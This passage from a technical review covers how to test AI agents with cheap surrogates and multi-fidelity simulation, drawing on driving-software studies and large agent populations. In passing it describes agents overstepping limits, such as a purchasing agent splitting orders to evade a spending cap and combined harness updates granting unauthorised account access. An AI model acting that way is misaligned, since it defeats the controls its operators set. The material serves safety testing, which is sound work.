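The surrogate fits its data perfectly but is wrong by a factor of about 20 at 30 percent hoarding. The error grows over several rounds. If agents decide again each round, with randomly mixed neighbours, hoarding that starts at 20 percent falls to 18, 15 and 11 percent and then dies out, while hoarding that starts at 30 percent rises to 35, 43, 58, 80 and 97 percent. The tipping point is about 23 percent, but in the surrogate hoarding dies out from any starting level.

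Researchers who study how behaviour spreads distinguish *simple contagion*, in which one contact can be enough, from *complex contagion*, which needs several. Many contagion models are pairwise, meaning that each active neighbour has a separate chance of triggering the behaviour in the agent. A pairwise model cannot reproduce the hoarding rule. One hoarding neighbour never has any effect, so the chance per neighbour must be zero, and four neighbours then have no effect in the model either. *Higher-order* models can reproduce the rule because they let a group of neighbours have an effect that its members do not have separately.

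Averaged models have a different weakness because they track only the overall share of active agents, not where those agents are. Imagine 10,000 agents on a square grid, 100 of them hoarding. If the hoarders are scattered at random, about six agents have two or more hoarding neighbours, and the hoarding soon stops. If the hoarders form a ten-by-ten block, each has at least two hoarding neighbours, so the hoarding continues indefinitely. An averaged model treats both cases the same because 1 percent of agents are hoarding in each.

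Some evidence suggests that groups of language models have thresholds. In He and colleagues' debate simulations, the apparent threshold of 40 AI agents may be real, or 20 agents may have had an effect too small to detect. The length of the campaign also mattered. When the researchers withdrew 80 AI agents after 10 rounds, the share of people on the agents' side ended 1 percentage point higher than without them. When they withdrew the agents after 30 rounds, it ended 5.5 points higher. A tester who ran only short campaigns would conclude that the influence soon fades.

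The wholesaler can cheaply avoid the error in the table by testing one full-model agent with scripted messages from its four neighbours. The test measures how often the agent hoards when zero, one, two, three or all four neighbours hoard. Running each case 50 times takes 250 calls, which cost about $9 at the earlier price for Astra. A cheap simulation that uses the measured responses and tracks which agents are connected would reproduce the tipping point. It could still be wrong if agents respond to what their neighbours write as well as to how many are hoarding.

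### Failures that need a capable agent

Some failures require an agent to do many things right. To get around a spending limit, a purchasing agent might have to complete ten steps, such as noticing that the limit applies to each order, splitting a large order, and finding suppliers that accept the parts. If it succeeds at each step with probability *s*, independently of the others, it completes all ten with probability *s*¹⁰. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success at each step would complete all ten in about 0.1 percent of runs, compared with about 60 percent of runs for an agent with a 95 percent chance.

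The weaker agent would need 1,024 runs on average to show this failure once, compared with 1.7 for the stronger agent. Even if each run of the stronger agent costs 50 times as much, finding the failure with it costs, on average, only as much as 84 runs of the weaker agent. And if the weaker agent can't do one of the ten steps at all, no number of runs will reveal the failure.

Real steps are not independent, and agents can often try again. One retry at each step would raise the weaker agent's rate to 5.6 percent and the stronger one's to 97.5 percent, so the gap narrows but remains large. Because the rise is so steep, a measurement of a screen's recall can also go out of date. If a new version of the deployed model raises its success rate per step from 70 to 90 percent, the failure rate rises from 3 to 35 percent, while the screening model still hardly ever shows the failure. Anyone who extrapolates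 from smaller models to larger ones has to allow for such jumps.

Weaker models also fail differently from stronger ones. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that use tools, found that 52 to 57 percent of stronger models' failures came from leaving out required tool calls. Weaker models more often called the wrong tool or made a wrong selection. A weak screening agent might therefore flag many scenarios in which it orders from the wrong supplier, but none in which the real agent would skip an approval check.

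### Safe components in an unsafe system

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional" because safe agents can form an unsafe system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formally proves a simple version of this claim. It describes a system by its capabilities and by rules for which combinations of capabilities unlock another. A set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never unlocks a forbidden one. The theorem is that two safe sets can be unsafe when combined.

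The proof needs only three capabilities. Suppose one of the wholesaler's agents can register new suppliers and another can approve payments. The third capability, paying a fictitious supplier, is forbidden and requires the other two, so the agents are unsafe together even though each is safe by itself.

The result requires at least one rule with more than one input. If every capability needed only one other, one of the two agents could reach alone anything they could reach together, so two safe agents would always be safe together. Spera also assumes that the agents pool everything they can do, and counts a system as unsafe if the forbidden outcome is possible, however unlikely. The theorem shows that testing components separately cannot guarantee a safe system, but it does not estimate how likely a failure is. Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is not new.

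The paper found rules with several inputs in 42.6 percent of 900 multi-step tool tasks from two public collections. Most such rules are harmless, such as a travel agent needing both flight and hotel prices before it can compare packages. Spera also claims that each added capability unlocks fewer new ones the more an agent already has, but the three-capability example contradicts this. The power to approve payments unlocks nothing on its own, but it unlocks the forbidden payment for an agent that can already register suppliers. So a tester can't add capabilities one at a time and stop when the additions no longer seem to matter.

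Safety does carry over from parts to whole in some systems. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, lets engineers combine modules that each meet their own safety condition, provided no two control the same output. *Global Types for Open Systems* (2018) proves that two safe communicating systems remain safe when joined through compatible interfaces. The wholesaler's forty agents violate *SOTER*'s rule against shared outputs because they all draw on one budget. If the ordering software enforced a fixed limit of one fortieth of the budget for each agent, the wholesaler would know without a simulation that they could not overspend together.

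The best evidence that such failures occur in AI agents comes from *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A harness is the software around an agent's model, including its memory, instructions and tools, and some agents update their own harness. In one illustration, an update to the instructions adds Bob to a list of authorised people, and an update to the memory adds a bank account that everyone on the list may use. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

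For each request, the researchers ran the agent with neither update, with each one separately, and with both. They kept only the cases in which the original agent was safe and, with either update alone, it stayed safe and could still do its task. No attacker was involved. On three sets of tests, both updates together caused a safety violation in 22 of 157 cases, 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243. They then tried three updates at a time on two of the sets, and found 15 failures in 138 cases and 3 in 578 where every single update and every pair had been safe. Even a screen that tested all pairs would have missed these 18 failures.

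The rates range from 0.5 to 18 percent, and Zhang and colleagues do not present them as estimates of how common the problem is in deployed agents. All the tests used one mid-sized model, and the 157 cases came from variants of a single banking task. One method that tested the whole harness after each update also missed 6 of the 22 failures in the banking task, although it made 1,200 extra runs per update. A test run exercises only the interactions that arise in it. Checking combinations while the agent was working, just before it acted, missed only two.

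Replacing the agent's model creates another new combination of harness and model. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 such combinations and found that safety depended on the combination, so a surrogate model in the wholesaler's own software may be safe where the real model is not.

### Many failures are simple

One argument for cheap screens is that most failures don't need rare combinations of conditions, and evidence from software supports this. Kuhn and colleagues mention two cases that needed only one condition. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because it flew with a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, and a zero in a database field disabled the warship USS Yorktown. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also describe the multi-agent threats in their own paper as "not yet widely observed in practice".

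Coding agents also cause harm in ordinary use. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures, none of which required an attacker. Over 65 percent of the incidents occurred during bug fixing and system configuration. Any reasonable screen would include these common tasks, but a common task may fail only under an unusual combination of conditions.

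Even a screen that never runs an agent can be useful. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a language model rated the difficulty of programming tasks, and the testers ran the agent on the fifth rated hardest. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this found 53 failures, compared with about 27 for a random fifth. Since a random fifth should contain a fifth of all failures, there were about 137 in total, and the screen found about 39 percent of them. These were failures to solve the task, which are easier to predict than unsafe behaviour.

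Rare combinations of conditions matter more as agents do more work. A failure that needs six conditions, each independently present in a tenth of runs, would probably never appear in the wholesaler's 10,000 scenarios, but it would occur about once a day in a service with a million runs a day. An attacker who can choose the conditions can produce all six at once.

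## Driving software tested in fast and detailed simulators

Some of the most direct measurements of what a fast simulation misses come from tests of driving software. Driving software is an autonomous agent that observes the road and acts, and each decision depends on where the last one left the car. Engineers can run the same scenario in a fast simulator and in a detailed one, then count the failures that appear only in the detailed one. Most of these experiments use the same driving software in both, so the difference in failures comes from the simulators.

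### Earlier methods

*Falsification* is the search for scenarios that make a system break a requirement, and *multi-fidelity* falsification uses simulators of different detail for that search. When Beard and Baheri published their grid-world method in 2022, they knew of only one earlier multi-fidelity study, in which information passed only from the simpler simulator to the detailed one. Beard and Baheri's method passed it both ways. Early in the search, it found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search in the detailed simulator alone, but the advantage disappeared once the method had learned how the detailed simulator behaved.

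Later methods choose the scenario and the level of detail together, using a statistical model of the results so far to pick the run expected to be most useful for the computation it needs. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) reports that this found failures with less computation than a search at full detail. Osikowicz, McMinn and Xing (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian optimization for simulation based autonomous driving systems testing*, apply the idea to driving, where testers can reduce the computation per run by lowering settings such as the simulator's frame rate.

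The robotaxi company Waymo has tried a similar method on real driving data. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) used 44,911 short recordings, each with 32 simulated continuations. A recording counted as a near-accident if the car came too close to a collision in about a quarter of its continuations, and the researchers set the limit so that 1 percent of recordings qualified. The screening tier used only 5 of the 32 continuations, which took 5/32 of the computation.

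With a budget equal to 50 full evaluations, the method learned which kinds of recording looked dangerous. The researchers then made about 2,250 full evaluations, favouring those kinds. They found 51 percent of the near-accidents, compared with 39 percent when the method had learned from full evaluations alone and 5 percent when they chose recordings at random. But the screening tier is a smaller sample from the same simulator, so its errors are random, and it doesn't consistently miss any kind of near-accident that full evaluations would catch. This makes it a much easier case than the wholesaler's.

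Engineers sometimes know in advance which details of a simulation matter. In *Task-Informed Fidelity Management for Speeding Up Robotics Simulation*, Tallavajhula, Kim and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot that unloads trucks and wrote rules that switch on the full physics only for boxes near the robot. This made the simulation up to three times as fast. When nobody can write such rules by hand, a tester has to learn them from data.

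### How SimFusion chooses a simulator

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) does this for two driving systems that also run on research vehicles: Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and FrenetiX, which plans a car's path. The experiments cover three scenarios and four simulators.

| Scenario | Fast simulator | Detailed simulator | Inputs to the classifier | What counts as a failure |
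|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, emergency braking | Autoware Mini's own | CARLA | 3 | Car is moving within 1 metre of a pedestrian |
| Autoware Mini, another car cuts in | Autoware Mini's own | CARLA | 4 | Less than 0.5 seconds to a collision |
| FrenetiX, lane change on a highway | CommonRoad | BeamNG.tech | 10 | Within 0.5 metres of another vehicle, or more than 2 metres from the goal |

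The three inputs for emergency braking, for example, are the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and how far away the car is when the pedestrian starts to cross. In CARLA, Autoware Mini has to detect the pedestrian from simulated laser scans. The fast simulator moves the car according to a simple formula and gives Autoware Mini the pedestrian's position, so it can't reveal failures to detect the pedestrian.

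The method works like this:

1. Before testing, the researchers run a set of scenarios in both simulators and record whether the two results agree. They used 592 scenarios in total.
2. They train a classifier to estimate, from a scenario's numbers alone, the probability that the two simulators will agree on it.
3. During testing, a search program proposes new scenarios. If the classifier puts the chance of agreement above 80 percent, the scenario runs in the fast simulator. Otherwise it runs in the detailed one.
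4. The search program scores each run by how close it came to a failure, then combines and alters the most dangerous scenarios to make new ones. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the time runs out.
5. The researchers check the fast simulator's failures in the detailed simulator and count only the ones that recur.

Unlike the wholesaler's pipeline, SimFusion chooses a simulator before running a scenario, so it can send a scenario to the detailed simulator even if the fast one would have shown nothing wrong. This could help with blind spots that a lower threshold can't fix, such as forged invoices in scanned attachments that the screening agents ignore. A classifier could learn that the screen and the full model tend to give different results on scenarios with attachments, and send them all to the full model.

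The weakness is in step 3. If the classifier wrongly predicts that the two simulators will agree, and the scenario passes in the fast one, the scenario is never checked again.

### Failures found, and their cost

Sorokin and colleagues compared SimFusion with three alternatives, giving each the same time per run: 3 hours for braking, 2.5 for the cut-in and 6 for FrenetiX. Two alternatives each used only one of the simulators. The third was surrogate-assisted testing, in a version from *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023). Its surrogate is a statistical model, trained on detailed runs, that predicts how close a scenario will come to a failure. If the prediction is clearly on one side of the limit, the tester accepts it without running a simulation. This surrogate replaces the whole simulation, including the road.

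The table shows the average number of confirmed failures in six runs. The researchers sorted all the failures into kinds by similarity, and the percentages show the share of known kinds that each method found.

| Scenario | Fast only | Detailed only | Surrogate-assisted | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 17 (23%) | 76 (60%) | 164 (11%) | 247 (94%) |
| Cut-in | 0 (0%) | 129 (83%) | 88 (17%) | 177 (100%) |
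| FrenetiX | 6 (22%) | 16 (77%) | 37 (55%) | 44 (88%) |

Cut-in scenarios are the clearest example of a blind spot in these results. Over six runs, the fast simulator tried 3,675 of them without producing one confirmed failure, while the detailed simulator found 772 in 1,920 tests. Running the fast simulator for longer would probably not have helped.

The surrogate's results show why a count of failures can mislead. In the braking scenario it found twice as many failures as detailed-only testing, but they belonged to far fewer kinds, presumably because the search kept producing variants of the same few. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023), a review with two replication studies, concludes that surrogates help a search reveal more failures, but warns about failures that come from invalid or unrealistic inputs. In the cut-in scenario the surrogate did worse than detailed-only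 testing even by simple count, and one of its six runs found only 15 failures. SimFusion did best on both measures, though the percentages leave out any kind of failure that none of the four methods found.

It's less clear why SimFusion did so well. The number of tests can't fully explain it, because in the cut-in scenario SimFusion tried 305 scenarios per run, slightly fewer than the 320 in detailed-only testing. Its search was better at finding dangerous scenarios: 58 percent of those it tried failed, compared with 40 percent in detailed-only testing. The paper credits the classifier, and reports that SimFusion found 17 percent more failures with Autoware Mini and 22 percent more with FrenetiX than a version that chose the simulator at random.

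For FrenetiX, SimFusion's 22 percent lead over random choice implies that random choice found about 36 failures per run, compared with 16 for detailed-only testing and 44 for SimFusion. So about 20 of SimFusion's 28 extra failures over detailed-only testing seem to come from mixing the two simulators, even at random, and only 8 from the classifier. One possible reason is that the fast simulator's score helps direct the search even when its pass-or-fail verdict is wrong.

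SimFusion moderately reduced the number of detailed runs, making 3,085 in total, 31 percent fewer than the 4,500 in detailed-only testing. It still sent about 62 percent of its scenarios to the detailed simulator, whereas the wholesaler's screen passes on less than 6 percent.

Collecting SimFusion's training data also took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini, more than twice as long as one braking run. Excluding that time, SimFusion needed 44 seconds per confirmed failure in the braking scenario. Spreading the collection time over six runs raises this to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for surrogate-assisted testing, including its own training. With only one run, SimFusion would need about 150 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds of detailed-only testing. From the second run onwards it is faster than detailed-only testing, as long as the classifier stays valid.

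All of this comes from one paper, which one of its authors, Stocco (2026), listed as under review in a talk.

### Failures missed

Sorokin and colleagues also did something like a random audit. They took a sample of the scenarios that SimFusion had run only in the fast simulator, because they had passed there, and ran them in the detailed one. In the braking scenario 20 percent failed, and for FrenetiX 16 percent did.

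These rates allow a rough estimate of recall. SimFusion sent about 1,010 scenarios to the fast simulator over its six braking runs. If nearly all of them passed, a miss rate of 20 percent means about 200 missed failures. With 1,481 confirmed failures, recall would then be about 88 percent. The same calculation for FrenetiX gives about 60 missed failures, 263 confirmed failures and a recall of 81 percent. If fewer scenarios passed, there were fewer misses and recall was higher.

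These estimates deserve limited confidence because the paper does not give the sample size. If it was 50 scenarios, the true miss rate in the braking scenario could be between about 10 and 34 percent. The estimates also cover only scenarios that the search proposed. When the fast simulator wrongly scores a scenario as safe, the search is less likely to try similar ones, and the estimates leave out failures in those it doesn't try.

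The fast simulator did much worse by itself. On the 592 scenarios run in both simulators, it caught at most 25.4 percent of the failures that the detailed one showed, on any reading of the paper's figures. The exact share is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. According to the text, the simulators agreed on 78.5 percent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX, and the fast simulator had more misses than false alarms. The precision and recall given in a footnote instead imply agreement of 62 percent for Autoware Mini and 78.5 percent for FrenetiX, with more false alarms than misses. The labels of the two systems may have been switched, but that would not explain the contradiction about misses and false alarms.

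The agreement rate was 62 or 78 percent, but nearly all of the agreement was on scenarios that passed. Only 1.7 percent of scenarios failed in both simulators. Since most of the fast simulator's alarms were false on any reading of the figures, a program that passed every scenario without simulating anything would have agreed with the detailed simulator more often than the fast simulator did. The wholesaler should therefore look at how often its screen agrees with the full model on scenarios that fail in full simulation, and ignore the overall agreement rate.

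The detailed simulator can be wrong too. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran three lane-keeping systems in three simulators. On one 70-metre road, the same software kept the car in its lane in one simulator but let it leave the lane in the other two. On average, only 47 percent of the failures they found in a single simulator and checked in the other two occurred there every time. The rest may be quirks of one simulator or real faults that the others can't reproduce, and there is no way to tell which without a test on a real road.

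That study also trained a classifier to predict which scenarios would produce disagreement, but used it to discard them. These scenarios tended to fall between clear passes and clear failures, where a small difference in physics or graphics can change the result. Discarding them makes sense for an engineer who wants only failures that are certain to be worth fixing, but a tester worried about missing failures would want to keep them.

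### Differences from language-model agents

Several things made the problem easier for SimFusion than it would be for the wholesaler.

The driving scenarios consist of a few numbers, and a classifier can learn from a few hundred examples how three speeds and distances affect agreement. The wholesaler's scenarios, however, are made of emails, invoices and price lists. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that cost-aware methods of this kind assume the parameters are already defined, and it derives them from records of real crashes. The wholesaler could do the same with its past purchasing errors, although these would come from human buyers or older software. It could also have a neural network summarise each scenario, as Sinha and colleagues did when they reduced every driving recording to 12 numbers. But the summary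 could leave out the detail that distinguishes a forged invoice from a genuine one, so that both get almost the same numbers.

Failure was also easy to define and measure. The search program can use the distance to a pedestrian to check whether it is getting closer to a failure, and the Waymo method doesn't work without such a score. For an agent that might overspend, the score could be how much of the budget is left. For an agent that either reveals a password or doesn't, a tester would have to invent a measure of how close it came.

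Both simulators ran the same driving software, and the researchers saw little variation between repeated runs. But the wholesaler's screen replaces the agent with a smaller model, so the classifier would have to learn how two language models differ, and might need new training data whenever either changes. Chance would also cause disagreements. If a scenario fails in 30 percent of full-model runs, two runs of the same model give different results 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The wholesaler would need to repeat each training scenario several times to tell whether the screen and the full model differ by more than chance.

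The fast driving simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones, so even a perfect classifier could not have saved much. For the wholesaler, a full run costs 50 times as much as a cheap one, so it saves almost the entire cost of a full run on every scenario it can safely leave to the screen. Cheap runs would also cost so little that the wholesaler could screen every scenario first and give the classifier the results along with each scenario's description.

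But running 592 scenarios once on both the screen and the full model to produce the training data would use about 30,000 units, compared with 37,750 for the wholesaler's whole pipeline. If the wholesaler chose the scenarios at random, only two or three would be misses, since there are 40 misses in 10,000 scenarios, and that is far too few for a classifier to learn what misses have in common. The wholesaler already reruns flagged cases, so using those would take no extra runs, but they contain no misses. It would have to choose training scenarios where it already suspects a blind spot, such as those with scanned invoices, so the classifier would learn little about unsuspected blind spots.

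## Large agent populations run on substitutes for the language model

The driving experiments kept the agent and simplified its surroundings. Studies of large populations instead keep the network that connects the agents and replace the language model that makes each agent's decisions, because calls to the model cost the most. Researchers have trained a small neural network to imitate the model, fitted a short formula to its answers, and used the real model for only a few of the agents' decisions.

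Most of these studies simulate human-like societies, whose agents hold opinions or decide whether to work. But they check the substitutes mainly against the language model's behaviour, and testers of AI agents need that same comparison.

### Predicting the result of a whole run

The most drastic shortcut is to skip the simulation and predict its result from the settings. *Modèles de Substitution pour les Modèles à base d'Agents* (Saves, Verstaevel and Gaudou, 2025) compares 13 ways of doing this for Schelling's segregation model, in which agents on a grid move whenever too many of their neighbours belong to other groups. The researchers trained each method on 250 runs, then used it to predict, for 750 other runs, whether the agents would eventually settle.

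The best method was wrong about 64 of the 750 runs, and the two worst were wrong about 384. Some errors were unavoidable because in 16 of the 200 combinations of settings, most of them close to a tipping point, the agents settled in some of the five repeats and not in others. A method that gives one answer per combination must get at least one of those repeats wrong, but this explains at most 32 of the 64 errors. The same method came only sixth at predicting how mixed the groups would be, so the best surrogate may depend on the question.

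Five numbers describe a run of Schelling's model, but a population of language-model agents usually needs more. A more common approach is therefore to simulate every agent but use a substitute for the language model to make its decisions.

### Training a neural network on the model's decisions

Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, describe a system called Light Society that simulates how opinions spread. It works like this:

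1. The researchers take about 400,000 pairs of personal profiles from an international survey. They give both people an opinion on a statement such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment", and ask Gemini 2.0 Flash, the *teacher* model, what the second person thinks after hearing from the first.
2. They train a small neural network to predict the answer (agree, disagree or neutral) from the two profiles and the two opinions.
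3. They run the neural network once on every combination of 10,000 speakers, 10,000 listeners and nine pairs of opinions, and store the 900 million answers in a table.
4. They connect a billion agents in a social network. In each of 100 rounds, about two million well-connected agents address their neighbours, and the program looks up each listener's new opinion in the table.

Since most speakers have several listeners, the simulation makes well over 200 million decisions from 400,000 calls to the teacher. This saves a great many calls, but the neural network has to fill in 2,250 table entries for every decision it has learned from.

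To check the surrogate, Guan and colleagues ran a smaller population of 10,000 agents five times, with the surrogate making 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the decisions. They describe the opinion curves as qualitatively consistent but do not quantify the differences in the main text.

They also repeated the billion-agent simulation five times with different random choices of speakers. The spread between runs stayed below 0.01 percent of the average, so random error is tiny in such a large population. But all five runs used the same table, so any mistake in it would affect all of them.

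The table is also specific to its topic and language. When the teacher produced the conversations in Chinese, listeners changed their minds about short videos in 30 percent of them, compared with 25 percent in French. The difference persisted in simulations of whole populations. A tester who changes the wording of the agents' instructions should therefore expect to need new training data.

### Accurate decisions can add up to a wrong total

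Guan and colleagues trained five kinds of surrogate on the same decisions. Two were standard statistical classifiers that used the survey answers directly, and two were neural networks that used numerical summaries of the written profiles. The fifth was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model that received the same prompt as the teacher.

The researchers measured accuracy on single decisions with the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The five surrogates scored almost equally, between 0.75 and 0.77 on the unemployment statement. But when the researchers compared how often listeners changed their minds at all, the surrogates differed from the teacher by 8.6 to 19.4 percentage points.

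Suppose the teacher's listeners change their minds in 30 of 100 conversations. One surrogate misses ten of these changes and makes no other errors, so its total is 20. Another misses six changes and predicts six that don't occur, so it makes 12 errors, but its total is 30 because they cancel. An accuracy score doesn't show the direction of the errors.

This also happened within a single surrogate. Guan and colleagues trained one of the neural networks on data about the statement that humans will build a city on Mars, and saved a copy of the network after each of its ten passes through the data.

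| Version saved | F1 score | Difference from the teacher's rate of changed minds |
|---|---|---|
| After pass 6 (highest F1) | 0.843 | 7.14 points |
| After pass 9 (smallest difference) | 0.835 | 2.48 points |

A tester who chose by F1 would have picked a version whose total was almost three times as far off. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend shortlisting surrogates by F1 and then choosing the one with the most accurate total.

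A surrogate used for screening needs to get more than the total right. The second surrogate in the example matches the total but misidentifies the conversations that change a listener's mind, so the wholesaler should also check its surrogate's recall on known failures.

### Fitting a formula to a few thousand answers

Itkin needs far fewer calls to the model because his surrogates have only 2 to 12 adjustable numbers. His main example is EconAgent, an economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. He asked a DeepSeek model to make these decisions in a range of situations, then fitted a formula to each decision, with six coefficients for inputs such as the interest rate and the current price signal. Collecting 3,000 decisions cost $0.44, after which the simulated economy ran on a laptop at any size.

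Before using an overall result to judge a surrogate, he also checked whether agents that ignore their situation produce it too, and other testers could do the same. EconAgent reported a correlation of −0.918 between unemployment and economic output, similar to real economies. Households that decided whether to work by tossing a coin produced −0.998, because output in EconAgent depends almost entirely on how many people work. A surrogate could therefore reproduce this correlation without having learned anything about the language model.

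The correlation between unemployment and inflation depends on the households' decisions. EconAgent reported −0.62. Itkin's surrogates gave −0.73 and −0.66 when he had asked DeepSeek to reason before answering, and −0.43 and +0.04 when he had not. Related models that were also asked to reason gave −0.78 and −0.84. The formula therefore describes one model under one kind of prompt.

### How the error depends on what agents perceive

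The cheapest version of this method replaces the whole population with a single average agent. To measure the resulting error, Itkin compares two calculations. In one, every agent takes its turn and we then average the results. In the other, we average the population first and let the surrogate take one turn. In symbols, the error is

‖PΦ − Φ̂P‖,

where Φ is one round of the real agents, Φ̂ is one round of the surrogate, and P is the step that reduces a population to its average.

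Suppose a purchasing agent has a 10 percent chance of hoarding stock if it expects prices to rise by 5 percent, a 20 percent chance if it expects a rise of 10 percent, and a 60 percent chance if it expects 15 percent. Half the agents expect 5 percent and half expect 15 percent. If each agent decides based on its own expectation, 35 percent of them hoard. If we average their expectations first, we get 10 percent, and the surrogate predicts that 20 percent hoard. The error is 15 percentage points whether there are a thousand agents or a million.

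If all the agents read the same forecast of 10 percent, both calculations give 20 percent, apart from chance variation that shrinks as the population grows. The error would also disappear if the probability rose in a straight line, from 10 to 35 to 60 percent. So the error depends on whether the agents receive the same information and on how curved their response to it is. Itkin uses this to predict, before running a simulation, how the error will change with population size, *N*.

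| What each agent reacts to | Error of a single average agent as *N* grows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One figure that everyone sees | Shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* | None needed |
| Its own imprecise reading of that figure | Shrinks, then levels off if the response is curved | A surrogate that allows for the spread of readings |
| A figure shared only within its community | Stays the same, and shrinks only with more communities | One average agent per community |
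| Its neighbours in a network | Depends on the network, and can grow | Tracking pairs of neighbours, and memory where it matters |

For agents with imprecise readings, the error levels off at a population of roughly

4*A*′² / (*A*″²σ²),

where *A*′ is the slope of the average response, *A*″ is its curvature, and σ is the spread of the readings. For DeepSeek's spending decisions, this came to about 25,000 agents. For its much more curved work decisions it was 29, and the error indeed stayed at 0.018 from 100 agents to 3,200.

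Itkin had not expected that second result. All five of his predictions for spending were correct, but two of the five for work were wrong, and he explained those errors by the curvature only afterwards. He then repeated the test with answers from models by five companies, and the three main predictions held for 12 of 13 sets of answers. He acknowledges that his files can't prove he made the predictions before seeing the results. Because the simulated individuals were copies of the fitted formula, the tests measure the error from averaging but not the error from replacing a language model with a formula.

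The wholesaler's agents all draw on one budget, so they belong in the first row of the table if each can see the balance. If they also exchange messages with a few neighbours, they belong in the last row too, like the earlier hoarding agents on a grid. The structure of the network can affect the results considerably. When Guan and colleagues had a language model make every decision for 1,000 agents, between 33 and 39 percent of the agents ended up as sceptics on three sparse networks, compared with 49 to 64 percent on three dense ones.

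Small errors can also build up over time. If each round multiplies the existing error by *L* and adds at most ε, the error after *T* rounds is at most

ε(*L*ᵀ − 1) / (*L* − 1).

With ε at 1 percentage point and *L* at 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 points. With *L* at 1.1, the limit on the error passes 100 points after 26 rounds and is useless. The wholesaler in the earlier hoarding example most needs a surrogate near the tipping point, but *L* is about 1.6 there, which makes the surrogate least reliable.

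### Where the formula fails

Itkin reports several cases in which a short formula was not enough.

In one well-known simulation, 25 language-model agents live in a small town, and word of a party reaches 13 of them. When surrogates replaced the language model and could all talk to one another, the news reached all 25 agents. When they could talk only to acquaintances, it reached about 7 agents if each had four acquaintances and about 19 if each had ten. The town's real social network was not available for this test, so the surrogates could match the published number only on an assumed, plausible network.

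A simulated stock market failed for a different reason. Its designers had found that extreme price movements were more common than a bell curve would predict, as in real markets. The surrogate traders reproduced the language model's trading behavior, such as following trends, but the extreme movements appeared only when Itkin made prices react more strongly to trades. Querying the model cannot show how strong that reaction should be, because it is a property of the market.

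The model's own behaviour can also change with group size. In another experiment, he showed models a list of other agents' opinions and asked them to choose one. GPT-4o followed a narrow majority in a short list, but became worse at detecting one as the list grew. He estimates that groups of more than about 900 such agents would fail to reach a consensus. When he added a count of each opinion to the prompt, the decline disappeared. A formula fitted to short lists would wrongly predict a consensus in groups of any size.

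More data doesn't always help. In the economy, surrogates with fewer than four inputs stayed inaccurate however many decisions Itkin used to fit them.

### Asking the real model about some of the agents

Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, keep the real model in the simulation but put only a small share of the decisions to it. In their method, Adaptive Prototype Simulation, each round has five steps:

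1. The program has already sorted the agents into groups with similar profiles. It picks representatives, called *prototypes*, from each group, and the language model decides for them.
2. The model also decides for the agents with the most unusual profiles, since no prototype resembles them.
3. Every other agent gets a mixture of the decisions of its five most similar prototypes. If the mixture is 80 percent "support" and 20 percent "oppose", the agent counts as 0.8 of a supporter in the totals, but it enters the next round as a supporter.
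4. The program audits a random sample of these other agents by asking the real model what they would have done.
5. It uses the audit to correct the totals, and gives more prototypes in the next round to groups where the audit found large errors.

The correction in step 5 uses the same idea as multifidelity Monte Carlo. For each possible decision *y*, the estimated share of agents that make it is

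average of *hᵢ* over all agents + (1/*N*) × sum over audited agents of (*zᵢ* − *hᵢ*)/ψ*ᵢ*.

Here *hᵢ* is the share of *y* in agent *i*'s mixture, *zᵢ* is 1 if the real model chooses *y* for that agent and 0 otherwise, and ψ*ᵢ* is the probability that the program audits the agent.

Suppose the real model decides for 1,000 of 10,000 purchasing agents, and the program estimates from them that 12 percent of all the agents hoard. It then audits 300 of the other 9,000. Their mixtures predicted that 12 percent would hoard, but 16 percent hoard when the real model decides for them. Each audited agent represents 30 agents, so the correction adds 360 hoarders and raises the estimate to 15.6 percent.

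As in that method, misleading substitutes don't bias the estimate as long as every agent outside steps 1 and 2 has a known chance of being in the audit. Zheng and colleagues measure the difference from a full run with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical. With the number of calls held constant at 12,300, the correction reduced the divergence from 0.075 to 0.019.

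The correction changes only the reported totals. The agents carry their uncorrected decisions into the next round, where their neighbours see them. In a check with 10,000 agents, the difference rose to 0.094 during the eight rounds but ended at 0.015, so these errors did not keep growing.

### The comparison with a trained surrogate

In the largest test, ten million agents reacted to eight stages of news about a chemical attack on a subway, each time choosing one of five attitudes to the government's response. Zheng and colleagues also ran the whole simulation with the real model, a small one called glm-4-flash, making 80 million calls. They compared their method with a surrogate adapted from Light Society and with a simpler method that copies one representative's decision to its whole group.

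| Method | Calls to the model | Difference from the full run | Agents with the correct final attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Prototype Simulation | 209,900 | 0.094 | 54.4% |
| One representative per group | 329,700 | 0.191 | 32.5% |
| Trained surrogate | 8 million | 0.264 | 41.1% |

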